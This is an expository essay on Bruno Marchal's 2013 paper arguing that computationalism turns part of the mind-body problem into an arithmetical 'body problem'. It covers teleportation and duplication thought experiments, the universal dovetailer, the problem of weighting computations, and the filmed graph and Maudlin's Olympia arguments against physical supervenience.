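# Bruno Marchal's "The Computationalist Reformulation of the Mind-Body Problem" (2013)

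## The paper, its hypothesis and its readers

*The Computationalist Reformulation of the Mind-Body Problem* is a paper by the Belgian logician Bruno Marchal, published in 2013 in *Progress in Biophysics and Molecular Biology*, volume 113, issue 1, pages 127 to 140. Marchal starts from an idea common in cognitive science, that a computer could run a person's mind without any change in what the person feels. He argues that this idea only turns part of the problem of how minds fit into a physical world into a problem in arithmetic, though many people who accept the idea think it solves, or nearly solves, the original problem. The arithmetical problem, called the body problem, is to explain from numbers and the theory of computation alone why observers come to believe in stable physical laws.

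The mind-body problem is the question of how mental life relates to the physical body. Pains, beliefs and intentions plainly depend on the brain and seem to move the body, yet a full physical description of a brain, neuron by neuron, contains no pain or belief. In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers called the part of the problem that concerns experience the "hard problem". Chalmers, as quoted in Vergauwen's *Language as Embodied Information* (2012), counts an organism as conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. One could explain how a brain tells red from green and produces the word "red" without explaining why any of this comes with an experience of red.

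Marchal thinks it is backwards to treat computationalism as part of the answer to the mind-body problem, as people usually do. *The Computational Theory of Mind*, an introduction from Cambridge University Press, for example, counts the theory's contribution to solving the problem among the main reasons for accepting it, along with its ability to explain mental phenomena. In the introduction to a more personal book, *The Amoeba's Secret* (2023), Marchal remarks that many people take the hypothesis to be a solution in itself, and hopes that the strong point of his work is to show that it is not.

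In the 2013 paper, Marchal claims only a partial reduction to arithmetic and leaves open whether the arithmetical problem has a solution. If it has one, he expects it to be closer to Plato than to Aristotle, with the physical world as the shadow of a larger, nonphysical reality that may be mathematical. He also says that the derivation is constructive, meaning that it gives a method for extracting physics from arithmetic, so that one could compare the result with observation. If computationalism is false, he adds, the same method would give a measure of how far we depart from it.

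### The three assumptions

"Computationalism" covers a family of views, and the argument depends on which one Marchal means. *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations* (Marchal, 2004), an earlier English version of the argument written for an invited talk, defines computationalism as the combination of three assumptions.

Marchal names the first after a patient who says "yes" to a doctor. It is the claim that a person's parts can be described at some level such that, if a doctor replaced them with digital ones that functioned correctly at that level, the person would notice no change in experience. In *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, Standish (2016) gives the example of a patient with terminal brain cancer whose doctor offers to replace the brain with a computer. The computer would run a program set up from the old brain's synaptic weights, the strengths of the connections between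 its neurons. Anyone who would accept the offer and expect to survive, at this or some finer level of detail, is a computationalist in Marchal's sense.

The assumption is about experience, so a replacement that talked and acted like the patient but felt nothing would not satisfy it. It takes the notion of experience for granted and includes no theory of what consciousness is. Marchal admits to relying instead on a certain amount of "grand-mother psychology", meaning people's ordinary understanding of being aware and of surviving an operation.

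The second assumption is the Church-Turing thesis, named after the logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing. A universal machine can run any program, as an ordinary computer could with unlimited memory. In Marchal's version of the thesis, all universal digital machines can compute the same functions on the whole numbers, and each can imitate any other exactly, apart from speed. He adds that they can do so by similar algorithms, which is useful because a person's experience might well depend on how the brain reaches its outputs as well as on the outputs themselves. The thesis is not itself about minds, but combined with the first assumption it implies that a patient who survives on one universal machine could survive on any other that runs the same program.

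The third assumption, arithmetical realism, is that statements about whole numbers are true or false independently of minds and of any physical universe. Marchal's examples include "1+1=2", the claim that there is no largest prime, Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes), and the statement that a given digital machine will eventually stop. The last example matters most to the argument, because it makes the behaviour of programs a matter of arithmetical fact, whether or not anyone builds a computer to run them.

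He separates this from a much stronger doctrine, which he calls Pythagorean and does not assume. It holds that only the whole numbers and their relations exist and that everything else derives from them. The 2013 claim that belief in physics must emerge from arithmetic alone can sound Pythagorean, but Marchal means it as a conclusion, so a critic who wants to reject it has to find fault with one of the three assumptions or with a step in the reasoning.

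The wording changes somewhat between the two papers. In 2004 the test is whether the patient would be aware of any change in experience, and in 2013 it is whether a computer could emulate us without altering our "private subjective feeling". The two tests are much the same. More confusingly, Marchal introduces his hypothesis in 2004 as a *stronger*, digital version of mechanism, but in 2013 as a *weaker* form than the one common in the literature. These descriptions are compatible because they compare the hypothesis with different claims. The claim that a person is a digital machine is more definite than the old, loose idea that people are machines of some kind, but it can still be less demanding than cognitive scientists' claims about which computations a mind consists of.

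### How fine a copy

The substitution level is the level, in the first assumption, at which a digital copy preserves experience. Marchal sets no limit on how fine it may be, which is the basis for the claim that his hypothesis is weak. In Standish's story, the patient who refuses a copy of the synaptic weights is then offered an emulation of the chemical and electrical properties of every atom in the brain. A patient who refuses that too can have a quantum-mechanical simulation of the elementary particles. The copy may also extend beyond the brain. Marchal calls whatever must be emulated for the person to survive the "generalised brain", and allows that it might be the whole Milky Way.

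Most versions of computationalism are stronger than Marchal's hypothesis. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers argues both that the right kind of computational structure is sufficient for having a mind and that computation provides a general framework for explaining cognitive processes. Marchal needs something like the first claim but not the second. His hypothesis could be true even if psychology never found a helpful computational explanation of anything, provided that some digital description, perhaps at the scale of particles, was enough for the copy. IRIDIA, an artificial-intelligence laboratory in Brussels, hosted a seminar on the same argument in May 2013, and the seminar's abstract describes the assumption as "logically very weak" (IRIDIA, 2013).

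A weak premise has consequences for more people. Anyone who believes that a copy at the level of neurons would be enough already accepts that some level is enough, and so must accept whatever follows from Marchal's version. But only the first assumption is weak. The full hypothesis also includes arithmetical realism, and a cognitive scientist could be a committed computationalist while thinking that numbers are a human invention.

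Choosing a finer level helps against someone who thinks that neuron-level copies leave out an important detail, but some opponents would reject a digital copy at any level. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorems that human minds are not machines. If they are right, no digital copy would reproduce what a mind does. Marchal rejects the argument and says he knows of no logician whom it has convinced. John Searle objects for a different reason, holding that running a program is never enough for having a mind, even if the program perfectly simulates every particle in a brain.

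If there is a correct level, nobody can know which it is. Marchal has the doctor bet on a level and gives two kinds of reason why nobody can do better than bet, the first of which concerns evidence. A copy that functions correctly will report that the operation went well, and this report gives an observer who doubted the procedure no reason to change their mind. In Marchal's example, a person in Brussels is copied, and the copy wakes up in Amsterdam while the original stays behind. The copy may be quite sure that it survived the journey, but it will never persuade the original. Marchal concludes that no such experiment could prove computationalism. Even for the copy, comparing how things feel now with how they felt before would not settle the matter, because the operation also produced its memory of how they felt before.

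His other reason comes from logic. In Marchal's account, those who have tried to repair Lucas's argument agree that incompleteness shows that if we are consistent machines, we cannot know which machine we are. Someone who knew their correct substitution level, and the program that describes them at that level, would know which machine they are. So under this form of computationalism, a correct level exists but no one could ever identify it with certainty. Surgery cannot test such a hypothesis, which is partly why Marchal looks for a test in physics.

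### A premise that Marchal does not defend

Marchal treats mechanism, the idea that people are machines, as a working hypothesis and asks what follows from it. Nearly all arguments about mechanism, which go back at least to Descartes and Hobbes, try instead to show that it is true or that it is false. Marchal thinks it reasonable to expect a contradiction, which would refute the hypothesis, but he warns against mistaking weirdness for one. In *The Amoeba's Secret* he writes the result as an implication, "comp → reversal", where "comp" is computationalism and the reversal is that physics derives from the study of machines' minds instead of the other way around.

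The argument is an implication, so a reader who is certain that matter is fundamental can accept every step and conclude that people are not digital machines. Marchal allows this, but observes that it is awkward because most materialists are also mechanists.

Marchal does not stay wholly neutral, however. On the same page where he says that his philosophical opinions are private, he writes that the work leads to the judgement that mechanism and the reversal are plausible, because they shed light on the interpretation of quantum physics. That judgement needs its own support, since one can accept the proof of the implication without being impressed by the resemblance to quantum physics, or vice versa.

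### From Toulouse to a biology journal

The argument in the 2013 paper first appeared in print 25 years earlier. IRIDIA's publication list includes a paper in French from a 1988 conference in Toulouse, *Informatique théorique et philosophie de l'esprit* ("Theoretical computer science and philosophy of mind"). Standish cites it as the origin of the filmed graph argument, Marchal's thought experiment against tying experience to the physical activity of a particular machine at a particular time. Standish cites a 1991 paper, *Mechanism and Personal Identity*, for the universal dovetailer, a program that runs every possible program a little at a time.

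Marchal defended his doctoral thesis, *Calculabilité, Physique et Cognition*, at the Université des Sciences et Technologies de Lille in 1998, and it won a university research prize from the newspaper *Le Monde* that year. The sociologist Edgar Morin, who chaired the prize jury, urged the winners to write about their work in a personal way, and Marchal responded with *The Amoeba's Secret*. The book opens with him as an eight-year-old in Brussels, asking questions that he attributes to a fear of death. The IRIDIA list also includes a five-page article by Jean-Paul Delahaye in the January 1998 issue of *Pour la Science*, which brought the thesis to French readers of popular science.

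The 2004 English statement divides the work into an informal eight-step argument and a mathematical part based on the logic of self-reference. A longer article, *Theoretical computer science and the natural sciences*, followed in *Physics of Life Reviews* in 2005.

The argument then appeared in a biology journal in connection with Integral Biomathics, a project that aims to give biology its own mathematics instead of one borrowed from physics. Marchal wrote the project's white paper with sixteen others (Simeonov, Brezina and colleagues, 2012). *Stepping Beyond the Newtonian Paradigm in Biology* holds that a living system is more than a machine because it refers to itself, and that classical computing suits such systems badly. Marchal's own hypothesis, however, is that people *are* digital machines, and he thinks machines are good at self-reference. He shares the project's interest in first-person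 description, meaning the world as it appears to the system under study. The contributors acknowledge that they left inconsistencies and antagonisms among themselves in place.

The following year the group filled a special issue of *Progress in Biophysics and Molecular Biology* on whether biology can create a profoundly new mathematics and computation. Marchal's paper is in a chapter on computation, alongside one by Hava Siegelmann on computing beyond the Turing machine and one by Ted Goranson and Beth Cardier on a logic for modelling systems. The issue's three editors called this chapter the kernel of the issue and its three papers brilliant. They also warned that readers might find the papers controversial and mutually exclusive. They had summarised the contributions to most other chapters, but they deliberately left these three without introduction or comment, and so gave no verdict on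 Marchal's argument.

A sequel, *The Universal Numbers. From Biology to Physics* (Marchal, 2015), appeared in the same journal in December 2015. Marchal announced online that it explained for the first time Eric Vandenbussche's solution to the first open problem in the 1998 thesis, and that it listed the problems still open. In 2004 he had described physics as reducing to the "psychology" of machines, but in the sequel's abstract he describes it as emerging from their "theology". By this he mainly means the whole truth about numbers and their relations, which goes beyond what any machine can prove.

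### Who has read it

The first citations came from inside the project, in *On some recent insights in Integral Biomathics* (Simeonov, Gomez-Ramirez and Siregar, 2013), a survey in the same special issue. It refers to the paper twice, once as an example of an elaborate form of logic and once for its "post-Gödelian" definition of a machine. Both references are brief, and neither discusses the paper's claim about physics. The survey gives slightly more attention to an older paper of Marchal's. Citing it, Simeonov and colleagues grant that the Turing machine is a poor metaphor for an organism but think it reasonable to build a mathematical biology on the universal machine and Church's thesis. Marchal commented on the survey before publication, so its citations of his work are hardly independent.

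Discussion of the argument seems to have taken place largely outside journals, on the Everything List, an online group for people interested in the idea that all possible universes exist. In 2004, Marchal thanked his correspondents there and on a second list, named after David Deutsch's book *The Fabric of Reality*. He also announced the paper's 2015 sequel on the Everything List. Members learned that the English translation of his book was on sale from a March 2014 thread titled *Amoeba's Secret, by Bruno Marchal available from Kindle store*.

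Russell Standish, who posted in that thread and translated the book with Kim Jones, also wrote the most direct examination of the argument by anyone other than Marchal. His 2016 paper discusses the filmed graph argument and the size of the physical universe. It draws on Marchal's texts of 1988, 1991 and 2004 but does not cite the 2013 paper. Marchal has also published alongside researchers on unusual models of computation. His section on computation and Eastern religion appears in *East-West paths to unconventional computing* (2017), a collection of short pieces by many authors.

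Philosophers of mind appear to have paid the 2013 paper little attention. They know an argument similar to one part of it from Tim Maudlin, who argued against combining computationalism with materialism in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 1989. Marchal says the two results were discovered independently and considers Maudlin's version more informative. Colin Klein targeted Maudlin's construction when he objected to this line of reasoning in *Philosophia* in 2015.

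## From copying a person to the body problem

In his 2004 statement of the argument, Marchal starts with a patient who survives with a digital brain, and seven steps later he arrives at a problem about the whole of physics. In each of the first six steps, he changes one detail in a story about a person who travels by copying machine and considers whether the traveller could notice the change. An eighth step rules out one way to avoid the problem.

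### Teleportation, with and without a wait

A machine in Brussels scans the traveller at or below the substitution level, destroys the body and sends the data to Helsinki by radio or by post. A second machine builds a new body there from local material. Anyone who would survive the doctor's operation would survive this trip, since the only difference is that the new parts are far from the old ones. Marchal assumes only "yes doctor" and that whoever set the scanner happened to bet on the right level. The trip adds one belief, "I arrived in Helsinki", to those the traveller already had. Marchal calls the enlarged set a consistent extension of the old one.

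In the second step, the Helsinki machine stores the data for a year before using it. Marchal now introduces two diaries. The traveller carries one into the booth, where it is destroyed and later rebuilt along with its owner, and an outside observer keeps the other. He defines the first-person view as the content of the traveller's diary and the third-person view as the content of the observer's. The booth has no clock or window, so the traveller's diary reads exactly as it would have without the wait, while the observer's records the year's delay. This step needs no new assumption, because a year in storage does not alter the data. Defining the first-person view this way has a drawback that appears later, which is that it excludes anything that makes no difference to the traveller's diary.

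### Washington and Moscow

In the third step, the Brussels machine sends the scan to both Washington and Moscow, and a machine in each city builds a traveller from it. This is compatible with quantum physics, which forbids perfect copies of an unknown quantum state, because the machines copy the state of a program, even if that program simulates a quantum brain.

Marchal's *UDA (Universal Dovetailer Argument)* (2000), a fifteen-step version that he posted to the Everything List, gives a reason to think that the traveller survives being duplicated. Suppose the traveller goes from the centre of the galaxy to its edge while a star explodes at the opposite edge. The explosion is too far away to affect the traveller's survival. If a second machine that builds a second traveller takes the place of the explosion, it is just as far away, so the first traveller still survives. By the same reasoning,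 so does the second. The argument needs an extra assumption, which Marchal calls "3-locality", that what happens far away does not affect the result of a computation.

Before leaving Brussels, the traveller wonders what the next diary entry will be. One copy will write "Washington" and the other "Moscow", and neither will write that it is in both. The observer and the traveller can both predict this, but the traveller cannot be sure of finding a particular city outside the booth. This first-person indeterminacy remains even if the traveller knows everything about the machines, unlike the unpredictability of the weather, which comes from imprecise knowledge of the starting conditions.

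Suppose that every copy returns to Brussels and makes the trip again, for ten rounds in all. The number of diaries doubles each round, reaching 1,024, and every possible sequence of ten cities appears in exactly one of them. One diary has ten Washingtons, 252 have exactly five, and 672, or about 66 per cent, have four, five or six. After a hundred rounds, more than 96 per cent of the diaries would have between 40 and 60 Washingtons. Most copies would therefore see what looks like a series of coin tosses.

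A clever guessing system would not help. If all the copies guessed before each round, using any fixed rule based on their diaries so far, exactly one of the 1,024 would get all ten right and exactly one would get all ten wrong.

Marchal assigns each city a probability of ½ because one could swap the cities without the traveller noticing, though he describes this as a simplification. Counting diaries supports the figure only if every diary counts equally. The later steps require only the weaker assumption that the traveller's weights, whatever they are, stay the same when the details change. Marchal also imagines machines that copy whole groups of people together. Members of a group see the same outcomes and can settle bets with one another, so the indeterminacy looks to them like ordinary public chance.

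### Whether "Where will I be?" means anything

John Clark argued for years on the Everything List that the traveller's question has no answer because it has no definite meaning. "Where will I be?" presupposes that "I" will refer to one person tomorrow, but by then it will apply equally to two. The traveller sets out from Helsinki, and Clark held that anyone there can already predict everything there is to predict, namely that the Moscow man will see Moscow and the Washington man will see Washington. If "the Helsinki man" means anyone who remembers being in Helsinki, then the Helsinki man will see both cities.

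Marchal replied by pointing back to the diaries. The traveller has to write down a prediction before pressing the button, and it counts as good only if both copies can later mark it correct. "I will die" and "I will see both cities at once" fail in both cities. "I will see Washington" fails in Moscow, and "I will see Moscow" fails in Washington. "I will see one or the other" passes. In another version, both copies get a cup of coffee on arrival, and Clark conceded, a little grudgingly, that the traveller can be sure of coffee. Marchal answered that, by the same standard, the traveller can be sure of seeing exactly one city, but not of which one.

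Resch (2013), in *For John Clark*, pointed to the physicist Hugh Everett, who removed the random jumps from quantum mechanics. In Everett's theory, a measurement leaves the observer in several states, each with a record of a single result, and the result only seems random to those observers. This is a respectable precedent for finding probability in a deterministic theory, but it does not settle what "I" refers to, since Clark's question applies equally to Everett's observers.

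After the machines have finished, a copy waiting in its closed booth does not know which city it is in. Asking about the city at this point, rather than before the copying, avoids two objections. Clark is right that the traveller beforehand lacks no fact that an outsider could supply, and even Standish, who accepts first-person indeterminacy, calls the earlier question ill-posed because it asks which of the future selves is the real one. After the copying, the "I" in "Which city am I in?" clearly refers to the person in the booth. Each copy has to give some weight to Washington and some to Moscow, which is enough for the rest of the argument.

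### Unequal delays, a surviving original and a simulated city

In the fourth step the Washington machine works at once and the Moscow machine waits a year. Neither copy can detect the wait, so Marchal concludes that it doesn't change the weights: if they were ½ and ½ before, they still are. The only premise he adds to the duplication story is the earlier point about stored data. The conclusion has an odd consequence, which Marchal had already noted in 2000. Although the traveller's survival in Washington does not depend on what happens in Moscow, the traveller's expectation of *being* in Washington does. It may even depend on whether somebody in Moscow switches the machine on a year later.

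The fifth step returns to the copy who wakes up in Amsterdam while the original stays in Brussels. Marchal treats staying in Brussels as equivalent to being destroyed and rebuilt there with no delay. The case is then another duplication with unequal delays, and the weights are again ½ and ½.

He admits that this is counterintuitive. In Brussels, someone has only taken a very detailed picture, and people do not normally expect to become their pictures. The step also conflicts with one reading of the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of personal identity, on which a person continues as whichever later candidate is closest in space and time. A follower of Nozick could say yes to the doctor, because the patient with the new brain has no closer rival, and still expect to stay in Brussels. The closed booth also helps here, because if the person in Brussels and the person in Amsterdam both wake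 behind a shut door with the same memories, neither can use closeness to work out which one they are.

Marchal's sixth step also requires the Church-Turing thesis. If any universal machine can run the traveller's program, the receiving machine can run it inside a simulated Washington or Moscow instead of building a body. The simulation only has to supply the right signals at the boundary of whatever the scan covered, and a more detailed simulation will keep up the illusion for longer. Marchal links this to the old argument that a dreamer cannot tell dreaming from waking. As long as the simulation holds up, no copy can tell that it is in one, so he again leaves the weights unchanged. They do not depend on when or where a machine reconstitutes the traveller, or on whether the surroundings are real.

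### A program that runs every program

So far, someone has had to choose to make the copies. For the seventh step, Marchal wants a single program that makes all of them by running every possible program. It can't run them to the end one after another, because some programs never end and it would get stuck on the first of these. One might hope to avoid this by using a language in which every program stops.

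A diagonal argument shows that this would leave something out. Call a function on the whole numbers *total* if it gives an answer for every number. Suppose there were a language whose programs computed all the total computable functions and no others, and whose grammar a machine could check. One could then list its programs in order of length, and alphabetically within each length, as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Define a new function g by this rule:

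g(n) = Pₙ(n) + 1

We compute g(5) by finding the fifth program on the list, running it on 5 and adding one. This always gives an answer, so g is total and computable, and the language must contain a program for it. If that is the *k*th program, Pₖ, then g(k) is Pₖ(k), because Pₖ computes g, but it is also Pₖ(k) + 1, by the definition of g. No number is one greater than itself, so the supposed language cannot exist.

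The same argument does not rule out an ordinary language such as FORTRAN, Marchal's example, because some FORTRAN programs never stop. One can write g in FORTRAN, but it runs forever when given its own number. So no program can decide, for every FORTRAN program, whether it computes a total function. If one could, it could be used to remove every program that does not, and the remaining programs would form the impossible list.

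A program that runs everything therefore has to take the endless programs along with the rest and interleave them. This is what the universal dovetailer does. In the schedule that Jean-Paul Delahaye described in *Pour la Science* (1998), each round brings in one new program and gives every program so far another turn. With one computational step per turn, and each program paired with a particular input, it begins like this:

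| Round | Moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | program 1, step 1 |
| 2 | program 1, step 2; program 2, step 1 |
| 3 | program 1, step 3; program 2, step 2; program 3, step 1 |
| 4 | program 1, step 4; program 2, step 3; program 3, step 2; program 4, step 1 |

Every step of every program has a definite place in the queue. For example, the thousandth step of program 50 is move number 549,726. Marchal has written working dovetailers, but Delahaye remarks that one always has to stop them before anything interesting happens.

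### Dropping a pen

Suppose the universe is big and long-lived enough for a physical computer to run the dovetailer forever, and that somebody is about to let go of a pen. By the "yes doctor" assumption, that person's present state is the state of some program. The dovetailer will reach that state infinitely often, because any program has infinitely many variants that do the same work with useless instructions added, and infinitely many others that match it up to this point and then continue differently.

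These runs may come billions of years apart, in fragments, inside simulated surroundings, but the earlier steps have ruled out ignoring them for any of those reasons. In some of the runs the pen falls, and in others it drifts up to the ceiling. The person holding the pen cannot know which run is theirs. Marchal calls absurd continuations, such as the one where the pen drifts upward, "white rabbits".

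The conclusion of the seventh step is that, in a universe large enough to run the dovetailer forever, correct predictions must come from a measure over all the computations that pass through one's present state, as seen from the first-person view. A measure assigns weights to sets of possibilities, as a probability does. "The pen will fall because of gravity" may still be true, but it is no longer a sufficient explanation. The body problem is the task of showing, from facts about computation, that the computations in which pens fall outweigh the others.

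Choosing a finer substitution level does not avoid the problem. If the person's generalised brain were the whole Milky Way, the dovetailer would still reach its state, only later. Marchal uses his eighth step to address a different objection, that the real universe may be too small to run the dovetailer.

### The missing weights

The seventh step shows that somebody who accepts the premises needs a measure, but it does not supply one or show that a suitable one exists. The difficulty appears even with copying machines. In his magazine article, Delahaye imagines a machine that secretly intercepts the traveller's data and makes a new copy every hour, forever. The chances of being each copy should add up to one, but if all the copies have the same weight, the total is either zero or infinite. Some copies must therefore count for more than others, and the story provides no basis for deciding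 which.

Exact copies cause a worse problem, which Marchal raised himself in 2000. A computer reconstitutes a traveller in ten simulated cities, one Washington and nine identical Moscows. If each run counts separately, the chance of Moscow is 9 in 10. But the nine Moscow diaries are the same, and Marchal has relied throughout on the principle that differences nobody can notice do not matter. The nine runs should then count as one, which makes the chance ½.

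This second way of counting leads to a false prediction when applied to the dovetailer. A brain with *n* on-off inputs has 2ⁿ possible patterns of input at the next moment, and the dovetailer runs them all. If each distinct pattern counts once, all of them are equally likely, and everyone should expect to experience white noise. People don't experience white noise, so Marchal concluded that either computationalism or this way of counting is wrong.

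Marchal assigned weight to whole histories instead of momentary states. Computations that stop can be arranged in a list, whereas those that never stop are at least as numerous as the real numbers, because the dovetailer also feeds programs every endless stream of input. He inferred that computations that stop have no weight, and therefore that we are immortal. Counting alone does not justify giving them no weight, since a measure can give positive weight to each item on a list. Marchal said he had never been able to define the symbol "::" in his formula for the probability of finding oneself in Washington, and he turned to provability logic largely for this reason.

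Standish offers an actual formula in an appendix to *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*. He fixes a universal machine and sorts its programs into classes, so that two programs share a class if their first *k* steps are equivalent, including what they would have done with different data. The weight of a class α is then

μ(α) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) × uₚ(α)

where the sum runs over all programs *p*, ℓ(p) is the length of *p* in bits, and uₚ(α) is 1 if *p* ever runs a program in the class and 0 if it does not. The factor 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the chance of producing *p* by tossing a coin for each bit. A 3-bit program contributes 1/8 and a 5-bit program 1/32, so classes that short programs can reach get more weight. This favours simple, regular histories over white noise, which is the right direction.

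It leaves much open, however. A dovetailer runs every program, so it adds the same amount to every class and gives no guidance about what to expect. Standish says the measure does not depend on the choice of universal machine, but weightings by program length normally agree between machines only up to a constant factor. To get from programs to experiences, he would also need a criterion for identifying conscious programs, so that he could restrict the measure to them. Marchal had doubted this kind of solution years earlier, when discussing a similar weighting by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. In Marchal's view, it works directly only if a person's generalised brain is the entire universe, so that one short program generates that person's whole history. Otherwise the same person appears in many programs, and one still has to combine them.

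The physicist Markus Müller, in *Law without law* (2020), reached a related theory by another route, although his references include Marchal's papers of 1988 and 1991. Müller starts from an observer's momentary state and assumes no external world. His one postulate is that universal induction determines the probabilities of what the observer sees next. Universal induction predicts from all the programs that could have produced the data so far, giving more weight to shorter ones.

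From this Müller proves that, in the long run, observers will see what looks like an external world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. He also suggests, more tentatively, that the theory might explain some basic features of quantum physics, such as the correlations between distant particles that violate Bell's inequality.

Müller's result is the best reason to think that the body problem could have a solution, since he derives stable laws from a rule about observers' states alone. But he postulates the rule, while Marchal has to derive his, because his proposed test of computationalism against observation works only if the hypothesis determines the weights. If it left them open, a wrong prediction would count against the chosen weighting, and a computationalist could try another.

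## Whether a small material universe avoids the conclusion

The seventh step assumes a universe big enough to run the dovetailer forever, which someone who believes that matter is fundamental can deny. If the physical universe is too small to run much of the dovetailer, it contains no rival computations in which the pen drifts upward, and ordinary physics still seems to predict what the pen will do. Marchal calls this move ad hoc and "disgraceful" but admits that logic allows it. In the eighth step, he tries to show that it doesn't avoid the conclusion.

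Assuming a small universe is more reasonable than Marchal suggests. Suppose a dovetailer takes programs in order of length. A program of a thousand bits, far too short to describe a brain, would come after about 10³⁰¹ shorter ones, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Standish imagines a universe that runs down before its dovetailer starts any conscious program. The only minds in it are those that physical objects such as brains run directly, so the nature of matter could affect what people observe. He associates this picture with ultrafinitism, which rejects the infinity of the whole numbers, because such a universe would only compute numbers up to some limit. But someone who believes in a small universe can accept that larger numbers exist even though nothing ever computes them, which is compatible with arithmetical realism.

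### The filmed graph

In the eighth step, Marchal argues against physical supervenience. One thing supervenes on another if the first cannot change without a change in the second. Standish gives the example of speech, which supervenes on the motion of air molecules, since saying "hello" instead of "hi" moves the air differently. According to physical supervenience, a pain that someone feels at a particular place and time supervenes on the physical activity there and then.

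The filmed graph argument assumes both computationalism and physical supervenience and tries to derive an absurdity. In Standish's account it goes roughly like this:

1. A network of simple elements, something like neurons, sits in a glass plate. The elements signal to one another with light. The network runs a program that, by computationalism, produces an experience. A dream is the simplest case, because it seems to need no input from outside.
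2. A camera films the network throughout the dream, without affecting it.
3. Someone cuts a link and runs the dream again, projecting the film onto the plate so that light still reaches the disconnected element at the right moment. Every element does what it did before. By physical supervenience, the dream is the same.
4. The experimenter cuts more links until none are left. The elements still light up in the same order, but none of them affects any other.
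5. The plate no longer helps to produce the sequence, so the experimenter takes it away. The projector's lamp has no role either, and the experimenter switches it off. Only a moving film remains.
6. Motion is relative, so a film that moves past a still observer is equivalent to a still film with an observer moving past it. Whether the dream occurs would then depend on whether somebody is moving relative to the film.

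Marchal rejects this conclusion as absurd and gives up physical supervenience. He keeps computationalism and attaches the dream to a type of computation rather than to what a particular machine does at a particular time.

In the 2013 paper, Marchal prepares for the third stage with an example in which part of a dreamer's brain is faulty and a cosmic event happens to supply the missing signal. The dreamer could notice the substitution only by sensing where the brain's internal signals came from, and nothing in the assumptions gives the dreamer that ability.

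The last two stages are weaker. Someone who believes in physical supervenience can refuse to remove the plate, because the flashing elements *are* the physical activity in question. LizR (2015) made a similar point in *The MGA revisited*, an Everything List discussion of Standish's paper, saying that a projected graph does not seem to be inert. In the same discussion, Bruce Kellett rejected the sixth stage. He thought that only the states matter, so a motionless film would do as well as a moving one and the observer is irrelevant. This avoids the absurdity about observers, but it implies that a film stored in its can is dreaming, which few materialists would be happy to accept.

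Marchal could stop at the fourth stage if he added the premise that elements which do not affect one another perform no computation and therefore have no experience. His definition of computationalism does not include this premise. It implies that the right computation is enough for an experience but leaves open whether something else might also be enough, so a person could say yes to the doctor and also believe that the projected film dreams.

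Standish raises a different worry, about the film's origin. The film exists only because the network really had the dream, and a different dream would have left a different film. Physical supervenience therefore has to mention a time and a place. Standish thinks that the dream depends only on the original run, and that replaying the film does not attach the dream to the time and place of the projection.

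Marchal himself writes in *The Amoeba's Secret* that his presentation of the argument no longer satisfies him, and he offers Tim Maudlin's argument as an alternative.

### Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, makes the missing premise explicit. He argues that three claims cannot all be true:

- *Sufficiency.* For any conscious state, there is a program and a starting memory such that every machine running that program on that memory has the state.
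- *Necessity.* A physical system is conscious only if it performs some nontrivial computation.
- *Supervenience.* Two systems with exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences, if any, over that period.

Maudlin starts with Klara, a clockwork computer whose program produces, say, a toothache. Klara's memory is a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. He rearranges the troughs into the order in which Klara visits them. If Klara returns to a trough, he puts a duplicate further along the row and connects the two with a pipe, so that they always hold the same information.

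Klara now only has to move steadily to the right, which a much simpler device can do. Maudlin builds an arm that travels along the row, filling and emptying troughs exactly as Klara would have. The arm makes the same movements whatever the troughs contain. By the necessity claim, the arm has no toothache, since it isn't processing information.

Maudlin then adds what the arm lacks, a way to respond to different contents of the troughs. Each trough gets a float, set at the level the water should be at when the arm arrives. A chain connects the float to a copy of Klara, and a block of wood between the copy's gears holds it in the right state for that point in the program. If the water were at the wrong level, the float would move and pull out the block, and that copy would take over from the arm. Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia. It responds to any contents of the troughs just as Klara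 would, so it runs Klara's program, and by the sufficiency claim it has a toothache.

With the original contents, however, no float moves and every Klara stays frozen. Only the arm is physically active, apart from the brief release of a latch at each trough. Supervenience requires the arm to have the same experience with or without the Klaras attached, but the other two claims require a toothache in one case and none in the other.

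Maudlin allows that water in pipes could have toothaches just as well as neurons can, so his argument does not rely on the strangeness of the materials. Scurfield (2005), in *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind*, describes a variant that replaces the spare Klaras with more arms, one for each path the program might have taken.

Maudlin keeps supervenience and concludes that running a program cannot be enough for consciousness. Marchal says that Maudlin assumed materialism and refuted computationalism, while he himself started from computationalism and refuted materialism. The inconsistency between the two views is no reason to prefer either one. Marchal also thinks Maudlin missed the reversal of physics and psychology because he did not notice that his own argument works at any substitution level.

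Maudlin allows that a silicon or hydraulic brain might be conscious, and says Olympia casts no doubt on this. Someone who agrees with him could accept a silicon brain from the doctor but refuse one built like Olympia. They would still be rejecting Marchal's hypothesis, because both replacements function correctly.

### What the machine would have done

An obvious objection to the film is that running a program involves more than passing through the right states. Standish describes two programs that each combine two registers, one with "or" and the other with "and". When both registers hold the same value, the programs give the same result, but they are still different programs because they would have given different results if the two values had differed. A film would show the same sequence whatever happened, so on this view it cannot be running the dreamer's program. Marchal replies by borrowing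 Maudlin's idle machinery, which restores all the missing responses without adding any activity.

A computationalist might answer that the machinery matters even while it is idle. Maudlin compares idle machinery to pins on a pinball table that the ball never comes near. Removing a few of these pins doesn't change the ball's path or the reasons it follows that path. It changes only what the ball would have done after a different launch.

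He then imagines hanging a thin piece of metal between the motionless gears of each Klara, without touching them. If a chain pulled out the wooden block, the gears would now jam on the metal. Olympia no longer runs the program, so according to the computationalist she no longer has a toothache. In another version, the chains slowly rust until they are too weak to pull out a block. The toothache must stop at that point, even though no chain has ever moved.

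The same puzzle arises for brains. Even if two recordings of a brain matched neuron for neuron, a computationalist would still have to ask whether someone had cut an unused connection before the second recording, leaving the person unconscious during it.

These consequences are strange, but a materialist can accept them. A piece of metal or a rusty chain is still a physical thing, and Maudlin himself says that what a system would do depends on its entire physical state. One can therefore reject Maudlin's supervenience claim and remain a materialist by holding that experience depends on a machine's physical structure as well as its activity.

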